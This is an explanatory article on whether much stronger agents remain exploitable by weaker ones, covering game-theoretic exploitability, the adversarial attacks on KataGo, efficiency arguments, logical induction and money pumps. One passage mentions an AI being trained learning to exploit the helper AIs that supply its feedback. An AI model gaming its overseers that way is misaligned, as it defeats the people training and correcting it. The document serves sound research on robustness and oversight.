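# Whether a much more capable agent would remain open to exploitation by weaker agents

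## What it means for a weaker agent to exploit a stronger one

In game theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a poker player, a trading firm or a chess program. An agent that chooses much better than its rivals usually beats them, but a weaker rival can exploit it by finding a flaw and repeatedly steering play towards it. The rival can win this way while remaining worse at nearly everything else. Researchers have studied this mostly in games, where fixed rules and a score make the winner clear. In the best-known case, programs that human amateurs can beat defeated superhuman Go programs. Nobody has settled whether the same thing could happen across a very large gap in ability, such as between people and a far more capable AI system, or whether it would benefit the weaker side much.

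### Average skill and worst-case play

Capability is how well an agent does on average across a domain's ordinary tasks or opponents, while robustness is how well it does in the worst case, against an opponent looking for its flaws. A program that always beats 999 of 1,000 opponents and always loses to the other one has an average win rate of 99.9% but a worst-case win rate of zero. David Wu, who first developed the Go program KataGo, made this distinction in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

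An exploit is a repeatable way for an opponent to make an agent do much worse than expected from its general skill. A single lucky win over a champion is not an exploit.

Wide gaps between an agent's average and worst-case performance appear in very different games. The best agent in *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test suite for competitive Pokémon, won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. The researchers then trained a new opponent specifically to beat the top-rated agent in each of four settings. After 3 million training steps, all four opponents were winning about 100% of their games. The gap also appears in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks share one score, so neither gains from the other's failure. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent that had learned the game with copies of itself scored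 240 with another copy and 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weakness. The search method excludes plain sabotage, because a partner who refused to cook would also produce a low score but would reveal nothing about the agent.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

To measure the worst case, game theorists start with the two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy is a complete rule for playing, which may include random choices. If u(π, σ) is the average payoff to an agent that plays strategy π against an opponent who plays σ, then the opponent's average payoff is −u(π, σ).

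The best response to π is the σ that makes u(π, σ) as small as possible. It does best against one fixed opponent and may do badly against others. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that fixing one player turns the game into a single-agent problem. The fixed player becomes part of the environment, so ordinary trial-and-error learning can search for a best response without any insight into why the opponent errs.

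An equilibrium strategy, or minimax strategy, is the π with the best worst-case result. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this type, the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold them to. This amount is the value of the game, V. An agent with an equilibrium strategy could publish it in advance and still average at least V against anyone. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this "perfect defence", though the guarantee means less in games with more than two players.

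Exploitability is the distance between V and what the agent gets against its best response:

E(π) = V − min u(π, σ)

The minimum is over every strategy σ available to the opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states the measure in this form, and Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states it from the opponent's side, as the best-responding opponent's gain beyond the value of the game. Both forms give the same number, which is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. Published figures are not always comparable, because many papers report a score for a pair of strategies, one for each player, and some add the two shortfalls while others average them. The same agent can therefore look twice as exploitable in one paper as in another.

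### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. As Nachbar (2023) explains in *Game Theory Basics I*, either player can guarantee that score on average by choosing evenly at random among the three moves. No strategy without randomness offers that guarantee. Nachbar illustrates this with an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart always plays rock and Lisa beats him by playing paper.

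Take an agent with a milder bias than Bart's. It plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and each round is independent of the last. An opponent who always makes the same move gets the following:

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (40%) | Against paper (30%) | Against scissors (30%) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 |
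| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The sum for paper is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.1. No mix of the three moves can do better than the best single move, so "always paper" is the best response, and the biased agent's exploitability is 0.1 per round.

That edge is small, so it shows reliably only over many rounds. After ten rounds, "always paper" is ahead by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so it will often be behind. After a thousand rounds, it is ahead by 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 26, so a loss is very unlikely.

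The exploiter also becomes easier to exploit. Anyone who notices that it always plays paper can play scissors and win a full point every round, so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the agent it beats. A more cautious exploiter could play rock one third of the time and paper two thirds. On average, it would earn about 0.067 points a round from the biased agent and lose at most 0.33 a round to any opponent. But every strategy that profits from the bias is itself exploitable to some degree, because it has to depart from the even mixture.

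### Why the winner need not be strong

The wins in this example form a loop, a property called non-transitivity. "Always paper" beats the biased agent by 0.1 a round, the biased agent beats "always scissors" by 0.1, and "always scissors" beats "always paper" by 1. In a game with such loops, a win over a strong agent is very weak evidence of the winner's general strength.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured how badly "always paper" does against a range of opponents. They collected 43 programs, most of them from competitions held in the early 2000s, and ran matches of a thousand rounds. Many of the programs try to predict the opponent's next move from the moves so far. They scored each program on its average result against the whole group and on its loss to the member that beat it worst. "Always paper" lost an average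 of about 614 points a match against the group.

Among the good programs as well, a high average did not guarantee a small worst-case loss. PhasenBott won an average of 232 points a match, more than most of the leading entries, but lost 112 to its worst opponent. Greenberg, which won the second of the old competitions, averaged 288 and lost no more than about 4 to any opponent. Purely random play was safe but averaged zero. Greenberg's worst case covers only the opponents in the group, however, and tests within the group underestimated how much its members could lose on average. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new learning programs against each of the 43, the average worst loss rose from 316 points to 420.

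The same trouble affects tests in larger games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scoring agents against a fixed set of opponents can favour brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but remain open to exploitation themselves. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, reports that agents closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart when each faced an opponent that had learned a best response to it. There was only one training run per agent, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

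Researchers disagree about how common non-transitivity is among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that games such as Go contain loops of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their proof, each strategy uses its opening moves to encode an identifying number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or deliberately loses according to a table. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including loops. Nobody would play like that in earnest, and Czarnecki and colleagues agree that such strategies are weak. They hypothesize that loops become rarer as skill rises. If height represents general strength and width represents the amount of non-transitivity, the game would be shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the upper tip. They found this shape in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity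 in Chess* (2021) found it again by counting three-way loops in real chess play.

If non-transitivity (where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) becomes rare enough at high skill levels, a weak agent has little chance of exploiting a sufficiently strong one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) regard their Go results as a counterexample, because the non-transitivity they found involved a program well above human level.

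### Telling an exploit from better play

A challenger can also beat a champion without exploiting it, by being the better player or by using more computation. Wang and colleagues used two checks to rule out these explanations. They recorded how much computation their adversary (the program trained to find an exploit) used in training and in play, because anyone can beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search deeper. They also looked for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim (the program it trains against), the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. In that case, the adversary must be using something specific to the victim. If a training method that used less computation had produced a player that was stronger all round, Wang and colleagues would have hesitated to call it an attack.

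Exploitability measures how badly an agent does against the opponent that does best against it, regardless of how hard that opponent is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so both have the maximum exploitability, even though the first is clearly the better player. The difficulty of finding a flaw matters when the exploiter is weaker, because a weaker agent can't use a flaw that only a stronger one could discover. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring this difficulty directly, for instance by the amount of training an exploiter needs.

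Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, judge an agent's robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary. They also consider whether an opponent can push the agent into game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and whether the agent can overcome its weak spots by thinking longer during play.

### Four ways of being weaker

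"Weaker" can mean at least four things: less skill at the task, less computing power during play, fewer resources used in training, or less general intelligence (the ability to learn and reason across many domains). An agent can be weaker in one of these ways and equal or stronger in another.

Wang and colleagues' adversaries were less skilled than KataGo, since they lost to amateurs. They also used less computing power during play. Before each move, a Go program searches a number of positions, called visits, and an adversary with 600 visits won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million. Training that adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Training an earlier one, which could beat KataGo only when KataGo searched little or not at all, took 0.13%. These percentages somewhat understate the adversaries' resources, because they leave out KataGo's own neural network,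 which the adversaries could consult during training and play to predict KataGo's replies.

Comparing the two programs is of little use for questions about general intelligence, because both have almost none. However, a Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games, copied its method without help from a computer, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert was weaker than KataGo at Go and could examine only a tiny fraction of the positions, but had far more general intelligence, as did the researchers who designed the attack. The Go results are therefore good evidence about opponents with less skill, computation and training, but much poorer evidence about opponents who also have less general intelligence, as people would against an AI system that surpassed them in every area.

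### Two questions in one

The question of whether a much more capable agent would remain open to exploitation has two parts. The first is whether more capable agents would still have flaws that a weaker opponent could find and use. The second is whether any such flaws would matter.

A weaker agent may be able to exploit a stronger one without doing it much harm. Suppose the biased agent from the example plays its exploiter in one round out of every hundred and earns 0.5 a round from everyone else. The flaw lowers its average earnings per round from 0.5 to 0.494, a loss it could reasonably ignore. The same flaw may be ruinous if the exploiter can choose the game, repeat it thousands of times, or raise the stakes on the rounds it expects to win.

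People who agree about the flaws disagree about the consequences. Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire results in automated trading or self-driving vehicles. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a blog post about the Go attacks, agreed that AI systems lack robustness against adversaries and that this matters in general. But the commenter denied that it causes trouble for one proposed use, in which helper AIs supply the feedback that trains another AI. The AI being trained might well learn to exploit its helpers, but the commenter thought the main effect would be that training needs somewhat more data.

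## The argument that a stronger agent leaves no error a weaker one can predict

The agent that plays rock 40% of the time loses to "always paper" only because it keeps its habit. If it could work out that its opponent was exploiting the habit, it would go back to playing each move a third of the time, and the opponent would lose its advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something like this to hold in general, so that an agent with enough cognitive power makes no errors that a weaker one can predict. If he is right, any exploit that depends on predicting a mistake should stop working once the gap in capability is wide enough.

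### Efficient relative to whom

Yudkowsky calls such an agent "efficient". Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. A chess program might be efficient relative to a beginner but not to a grandmaster.

Epistemic efficiency concerns the agent's estimates. A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, and its estimate might be far off. But nobody should be able to predict that the estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate accordingly.

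An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy gets at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy the observer can think of. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If someone predicts that it will follow plan X, but plan Y looks to us as if it would make more paperclips, we should expect it not to follow X. If it follows X anyway, we should conclude that Y has a flaw we missed, or that X will do better than we thought.

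### Stock prices and chess moves

The price of a heavily traded share is the closest everyday approximation to epistemic efficiency. Under the efficient market hypothesis, these prices already reflect the information available to traders. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who claims a reliable way of predicting 10% monthly moves in the shares of large American companies is mistaken. Prices can still be badly wrong, and they sometimes correct sharply, but people can't reliably predict when. He gives little weight to even a long run of profits, because someone who earns steady money by selling options may just be collecting small sums until a rare, very large loss arrives. One commenter on the article described playing a trading game against better players, where the market might well be wrong and any one bet might pay off, but betting at all would lose money on average.

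The analogy applies only to estimates. A share price is a kind of forecast, and traders who spot an error in it earn money by correcting it. No comparable market exists for strategies. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to create a market that would produce a nuclear reactor design no outsider could improve on.

His example for strategies is chess. An amateur who sees a modern chess program make an odd move should assume that the move is good and that they have missed its point. When he wrote the article, though, he thought a strong player with hours to spare might still find a better move. He wrote that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown "outside of very limited domains" such as tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy. Go fits the argument less well than chess, since amateurs can recognise some of KataGo's blunders. Companies aren't instrumentally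 efficient either. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or corrects another mistake that investors had known about for years.

### The residual-error argument

Another comment on the Arbital article offers a short proof by contradiction that stronger agents become efficient. It assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too. It would then know about a bias and have left it in place, which contradicts the first assumption.

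A little algebra shows what the correction is worth. Let X be the true quantity, x the stronger agent's estimate, and w everything the weaker agent has worked out. The error that the weaker agent predicts is

b = E[X − x | w]

where E[ · | w] means the average given w. If the stronger agent also has w, it can report x + b instead of x, and its average squared error falls by exactly b². So as long as b is not zero, the stronger agent can improve its estimate for free. Once it has made every such improvement, no w that it has access to predicts the direction of its errors. It will still make errors.

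The proof in the comment assumes that an agent better at predicting errors will predict every error the other party predicts, which does not follow. Suppose an AI foresees 990 of its 1,000 possible errors and a person foresees only 20 of them. If one of the person's 20 is among the ten the AI missed, the person has found an exploit, and one may be enough. Finding one's own flaws is therefore another task in which good average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance.

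The argument needs stronger premises to close that gap. The stronger agent must be able to follow every line of thought the weaker one can, must actually do so before the error harms it, and must be able to act on what it finds.

### Whether those premises hold

Yudkowsky accepts that the argument requires the agent to be able to think whatever its observer can think. If people could consider a true hypothesis that the agent could not, they would sometimes predict better than it did. Similarly, they could sometimes beat it with a strategy it could not consider. The premise is plausible for an AI with much more general intelligence than people, which could presumably reconstruct a person's reasoning, but it is plainly false for a program that only plays Go. Even an agent that can follow all of an observer's reasoning may lack the observer's information. A mediocre investor with a private tip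 can beat a brilliant one without it. Likewise, a person who has a copy of a program can play thousands of private games against it and learn where it goes wrong, while the copy in public use learns nothing from those games.

Which agent would find a weakness first is harder to judge. The weaker agent needs only one successful line of thought and may have had months to find it, while the stronger agent has to cover everything an opponent might try. Suppose there are a million possible weaknesses, and each takes an ordinary person an hour to check. A thousand people sharing the work would finish in 1,000 hours. An AI that worked 100 times as fast as one person would need 10,000 hours, so the people would probably finish first. At 10,000 times the speed, the AI would need only 100 hours, and the people would probably be too late. A real AI would also be better at choosing where to look, but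 it would have other things to do. The example suggests that a wide enough gap in ability does help, but that being smarter than any one opponent may not be enough when there are many.

An agent may also know about an error and be unable to remove it. Investors who recognise a company's mistake, for example, usually have no way to profit from correcting it, so the mistake persists. Similarly, a trained program whose parameters no longer change keeps its errors even if its developers know exactly what is wrong. In a contest, a correction can also be predictable. An agent that responds to "always paper" by switching to "always scissors" has fixed one error but can now be beaten easily with rock. More generally, an opponent who can compute a fixed predictor's forecast can always do the opposite.

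Greater intelligence should make the requirements on reasoning and speed easier to meet. It helps less with the requirement that the agent be able to act, because that ability depends partly on how people have built and deployed the system.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that efficiency is a much stronger assumption than most arguments about AI need. He reads epistemic efficiency as roughly "smarter in every way" than the observer, and notes that most discussions are about systems that are smarter than people in some ways. He thinks neither an AI's economic value nor the problem of making it safe changes in kind when people lose their last remaining advantage over it. It only becomes harder for people to do anything useful. So efficiency would be enough to produce many interesting consequences, but almost all of them could occur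 without it.

According to the reply on the page, efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but it is very plausible given enough cognitive power and has precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. The reply also includes the argument that an AI that was efficient in no domain would hardly matter, since it could not even play superhuman chess.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether corporations are a fair comparison for superintelligence, not about exploits. But the objection applies here too. An exploit is a way for a weaker agent to do something useful, so it falls under Christiano's exception, and anyone who wants to rule out exploits needs the strong assumption. An AI might transform the economy, or be impossible to control, while people could still foresee its mistakes in a few areas. Evidence that a system is powerful therefore does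 not show that people can no longer predict any of its mistakes. Christiano was willing to start from something like epistemic efficiency relative to an average college graduate, which would leave experts plenty of room to predict the system's errors.

### Logical induction

The closest thing to a theorem on this subject comes from work on mathematical uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked in *Logical Induction* how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to claims it has not yet proved or refuted, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7".

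An older tradition defines rational beliefs as those that rule out a Dutch book, a set of bets that the reasoner accepts but that together guarantee it a loss. No reasoner can meet this standard in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't can sell it a losing bet, however much cleverer the reasoner is in general. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time and ignoring any loss that stops growing.

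The reasoner works like a market. On day n it posts a price P_n(φ), between 0 and 1, for each mathematical sentence φ, and it must buy or sell at that price. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. A slow process of deduction proves more theorems each day. A trader is a program that produces a rule each day for turning the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. A trader is "efficiently computable" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

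Garrabrant and colleagues judge whether a trader is winning by valuing its holdings in every possible world that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if those values have a lower bound but no upper bound over time. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 100, the trader has never had more than $50 at risk. By day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and it keeps gaining 50 cents a day.

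The trader does not need to know which claims are true. Suppose mathematicians can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but cannot prove either one on its own. If the market sells shares in them at 20 and 30 cents, and each share pays $1 if its sentence is true, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 and be certain of getting back at least $10. A very simple program that checks for this kind of inconsistency could bankrupt a market whose prices reflected far more mathematical knowledge than the program contained.

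Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version, explains the intuition. If prices failed to reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could profit from it forever, so the prices must eventually reflect it. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the result as a precise formulation of the efficient market hypothesis, which gives Yudkowsky's analogy a mathematical form.

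One consequence is close to epistemic efficiency. Suppose a fast program writes out a list of sentences, each provable or refutable, and a fast rule picks out those on which the market might be biased. For any such list and rule, if the average gap between price and truth on the selected sentences converges, it converges to zero.

The market's average bias may not settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is all true or all false depending on a digit of π too remote to compute in time. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each new block, but after a long block of true sentences the market's past prices look far too low on average, and after a longer block of false ones they look far too high. The bias does shrink to zero if a fast program can check the earlier cases before the market has to price the next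 one.

### How the market keeps ahead of its traders

The construction implements the residual-error argument directly. It starts from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, and on day n it uses the first n. It makes many copies of each trader with different budgets, and scales down the trades of the copy with budget b so that this copy can never lose more than b dollars. It then adds the copies into one combined trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).

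Before posting its prices, the market works out how the combined trader would respond to any prices it might post, and searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any possible world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that such prices exist. Roughly, the market raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, until the trader either stops trading or is buying at about $1 and selling at about $0, where there is almost nothing to gain.

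The combined trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1 over all days. If one of its members made unlimited gains, the combined trader would too, because that member has a fixed share of it and the budgets limit the weighted losses of all the others to $2 in total. The prices prevent this, so no member can make unlimited gains.

The market satisfies the argument's premises by design. It runs every trader on the list before it trades, and it can change any price. The one restriction on the traders is that their orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this restriction, a trader could profit at every price on a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 or above. A trader whose orders must change gradually from buying to selling makes no trade at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction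 as letting traders read the prices with only finite precision.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows any finite loss, however large. The inequalities in its proof imply a ceiling on what each trader can win. If trader number k never falls as much as b dollars behind, its winnings from day k onwards stay below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With b = 1, that ceiling is about $6,000 for the tenth trader on the list, $6.3 million for the twentieth and 7.6 × 10^30 dollars for the hundredth. Actual losses could be far smaller, but a real agent could lose everything it owned in the first week and its losses would still be finite.

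There is also no general way to calculate how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take each provable sentence and give a date after which its price stays close to $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, by checking its price after that date, and no program can decide that in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

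The market also needs a very large amount of computation, because it simulates an ever-growing list of traders and finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and state that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They note that a market built to withstand only traders whose running time grows in proportion to n would need less computation, but it would miss patterns that slower traders could find. Either market is protected only against the kind of trader it was built to withstand.

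*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) extends the proof method to claims that no finite amount of evidence could settle. It uses a similar combined trader and again shows that no trader in the market can make unlimited gains. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests letting φ stand for "the opponent will cooperate", so that an agent could put a probability on another agent's choice while still looking for a proof.

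### From estimates to decisions

Logical induction is a theory of beliefs, but a player in a game loses through its choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a similar theory for choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions and predicts its reward for each. The agent is guided by a set of competing hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward.

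The agent has to meet two conditions. In the long run, its predictions must not exceed its rewards on average. And if some hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its predictions in total. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays the reward it predicted and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so it can eventually afford another test.

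Suppose one option pays 0.6 for certain and the other pays the value of a binary digit of π (0 or 1) that is too far along to calculate. Standard decision theory recommends working out the digit. After enough similar choices, an agent of this kind learns to value such digits at about 0.5 and takes the 0.6. It may choose badly at first, because the theory of such agents puts no limit on early mistakes.

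Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if one option always guarantees some reward, and a fast program can identify that option, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. For example, if the agent could always get 0.5, a clever opponent could not hold its long-run average down to 0.4.

The argument holds even when the opponent can predict the agent. In one example, a safe option pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the safe one and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows the program can always tell which option would have paid more. But the agent can't use this knowledge, since acting on it would change the risky option's payoff. It learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, which is the best it can do.

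As with logical induction, the agent needs more computation than its hypotheses use. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit cannot itself run within that limit. A time limit larger by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly is enough, though. A stronger agent can therefore satisfy the criterion eventually without a vast advantage in computing power, although it would presumably take longer with a small one.

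The criterion gives much less protection in games where safety depends on being unpredictable. When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, they can settle into nearly any pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by always making the same move. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always makes the same move can lose every round, so under the theorem an agent can fully satisfy the criterion while losing 99% of its rounds and winning 1%. Trying other moves doesn't help if the opponent predicts each one and plays the move that beats it. The theorem holds whichever player covers more hypotheses, but it doesn't establish how much computation the winner would need to make those predictions.

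Random play would solve the problem, as it did for the biased agent. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can randomize in ways its environment can't predict could meet a stricter standard from learning theory, which limits how far the agent falls behind its best adviser. They decline to require a rational agent to randomize, partly because meeting that standard can mean accepting lower rewards.

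## Sure-loss trades and other faults in how an agent decides

Even an agent that predicts very well can lose to a weaker one if it decides badly. The standard example is an agent whose preferences run in a circle, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge it a small fee for each swap to something it prefers, until it has what it started with and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, argue that sufficiently capable agents will get rid of the faults that make this possible, and will then behave as if they were maximising expected utility. If so, weaker agents will need another way to exploit them.

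### How a money pump works

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the example of an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the agent would pay at least a penny to satisfy any of these preferences, and it starts with a slice of onion. A trader offers to swap the onion for mushroom for one penny, then the mushroom for pineapple for another, then the pineapple for onion for a third. The agent accepts every time and ends up with onion again and three cents less. If the trader keeps going, an agent with $10 will have nothing left after 1,000 swaps.

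This pump works only on an agent that considers each offer on its own. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson considers an agent that knows exactly these three offers are coming and that the trader will leave at the first refusal. The agent can see that if it holds the pineapple slice, it will pay to swap it for onion. Accepting the second swap would therefore lead back to onion, which it likes less than the mushroom slice it would be giving up. So it pays a penny for the first swap, which gets it a slice it prefers, and refuses the second.

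Gustafsson then describes a pump that works even on agents with foresight. The trader makes three offers in a fixed order, which the agent knows in advance, and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

| Offer to an agent holding onion | What it expects to end up with if it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a penny to keep the onion and end the trading | Pineapple | Accepts |
| 2. Swap the onion for pineapple, free | Mushroom | Would accept |
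| 3. Swap the onion for mushroom, free | Onion | Would accept |

The agent works backwards from the last offer. It would take the mushroom there, so at the second offer it would be choosing between pineapple and mushroom, and it would take the pineapple. That makes the first offer a choice between pineapple and onion minus a penny, so it pays the penny. It could have kept the onion for free by refusing all three offers. With more rounds, Gustafsson extends the scheme until the agent pays over $1,000,000. Some philosophers reject backward reasoning as a rule for making a series of choices, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), but for an agent that uses it, foresight doesn't guarantee protection.

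### From money pumps to expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a prize has a utility of 10 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, a 30% chance of the prize has an expected utility of 3. An agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility when its choices fit some set of utilities and probabilities, whether or not it does this arithmetic.

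John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery that might give it A to the same lottery with B in A's place.
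- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

The pizza agent breaks the second axiom. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, claimed that any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation, by which he means losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own standards. Competitors have a reason to look for such faults, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that somebody is already exploiting. Omohundro expects an AI that can redesign itself to look for every weakness it might have and remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

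Yudkowsky makes a similar case and also accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he suggests that people might be unable to see a powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies, so it would look consistent to us. This applies the idea of relative efficiency to preferences. An AI might still have circular preferences that only a more capable agent could detect, and a weaker agent could not deliberately make money from them.

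### Bales's reply

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails. Harris's *Summary* breaks that argument into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

The second claim fails because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. These preferences violate continuity, and a trader might charge this person a lot for safety. But the person gets some safety in return, so the trade isn't a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms, agrees that the argument for continuity is only "almost"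 a money-pump argument.

Bales's case against the first claim matters more for exploits, because it applies even to agents that a trader could pump. He agrees that the work people put into making AI systems competent should also make them less exploitable. But removing a fault takes resources that could have gone into something else, such as a better understanding of finance, so he expects this work to remove a fault only where the benefit justifies the resources. For example, if an agent lost a penny to a pump once a day, it would lose $3.65 a year, and spending $1,000 to find and remove the fault would take about 274 years to pay off.

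Companies are one of Bales's examples. They face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol choose Z over X. In principle, a consultant could charge this board a fee for each change of plan until it was back at the plan it started with. Companies run this way survive anyway, so Bales infers that the flaw does little harm in practice or that majority voting has advantages that outweigh it. He makes the same point about democracies, whose preferences can change with each new government.

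He also doubts that greater intelligence reliably brings greater consistency. Many animals come closer than people do to satisfying the axioms. An agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent, and checking them all quickly becomes impractical, since thirty yes-or-no facts can describe over a billion situations. The agent can ignore some of the facts, but then it loses whatever it could have gained by using them.

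Immunity to money pumps is also less valuable than it looks, because an agent that can be pumped loses nothing unless someone actually does it. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods involved. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Bales notes, however, that an adversary who could read the AI's code might find such flaws more easily, which would make immunity more valuable.

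An agent immune to money pumps is also still open to most of what people ordinarily mean by exploitation. A fraudster can sell a forged painting to someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom, and a better-informed investor can profit at that person's expense. Threats also work on people with consistent preferences. Since an exploiter can choose among all these methods, an agent that has worked hard to close off money pumps may only have changed which method is used against it.

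As for the third claim, almost any behaviour maximises expected utility for some set of utilities. An agent that wanted mushroom at noon, pineapple at one o'clock and onion at two would buy the same slices as the pizza agent and lose nothing by its own standards. An observer therefore can't tell from the trades whether a trader is exploiting an agent without knowing something about what the agent wants.

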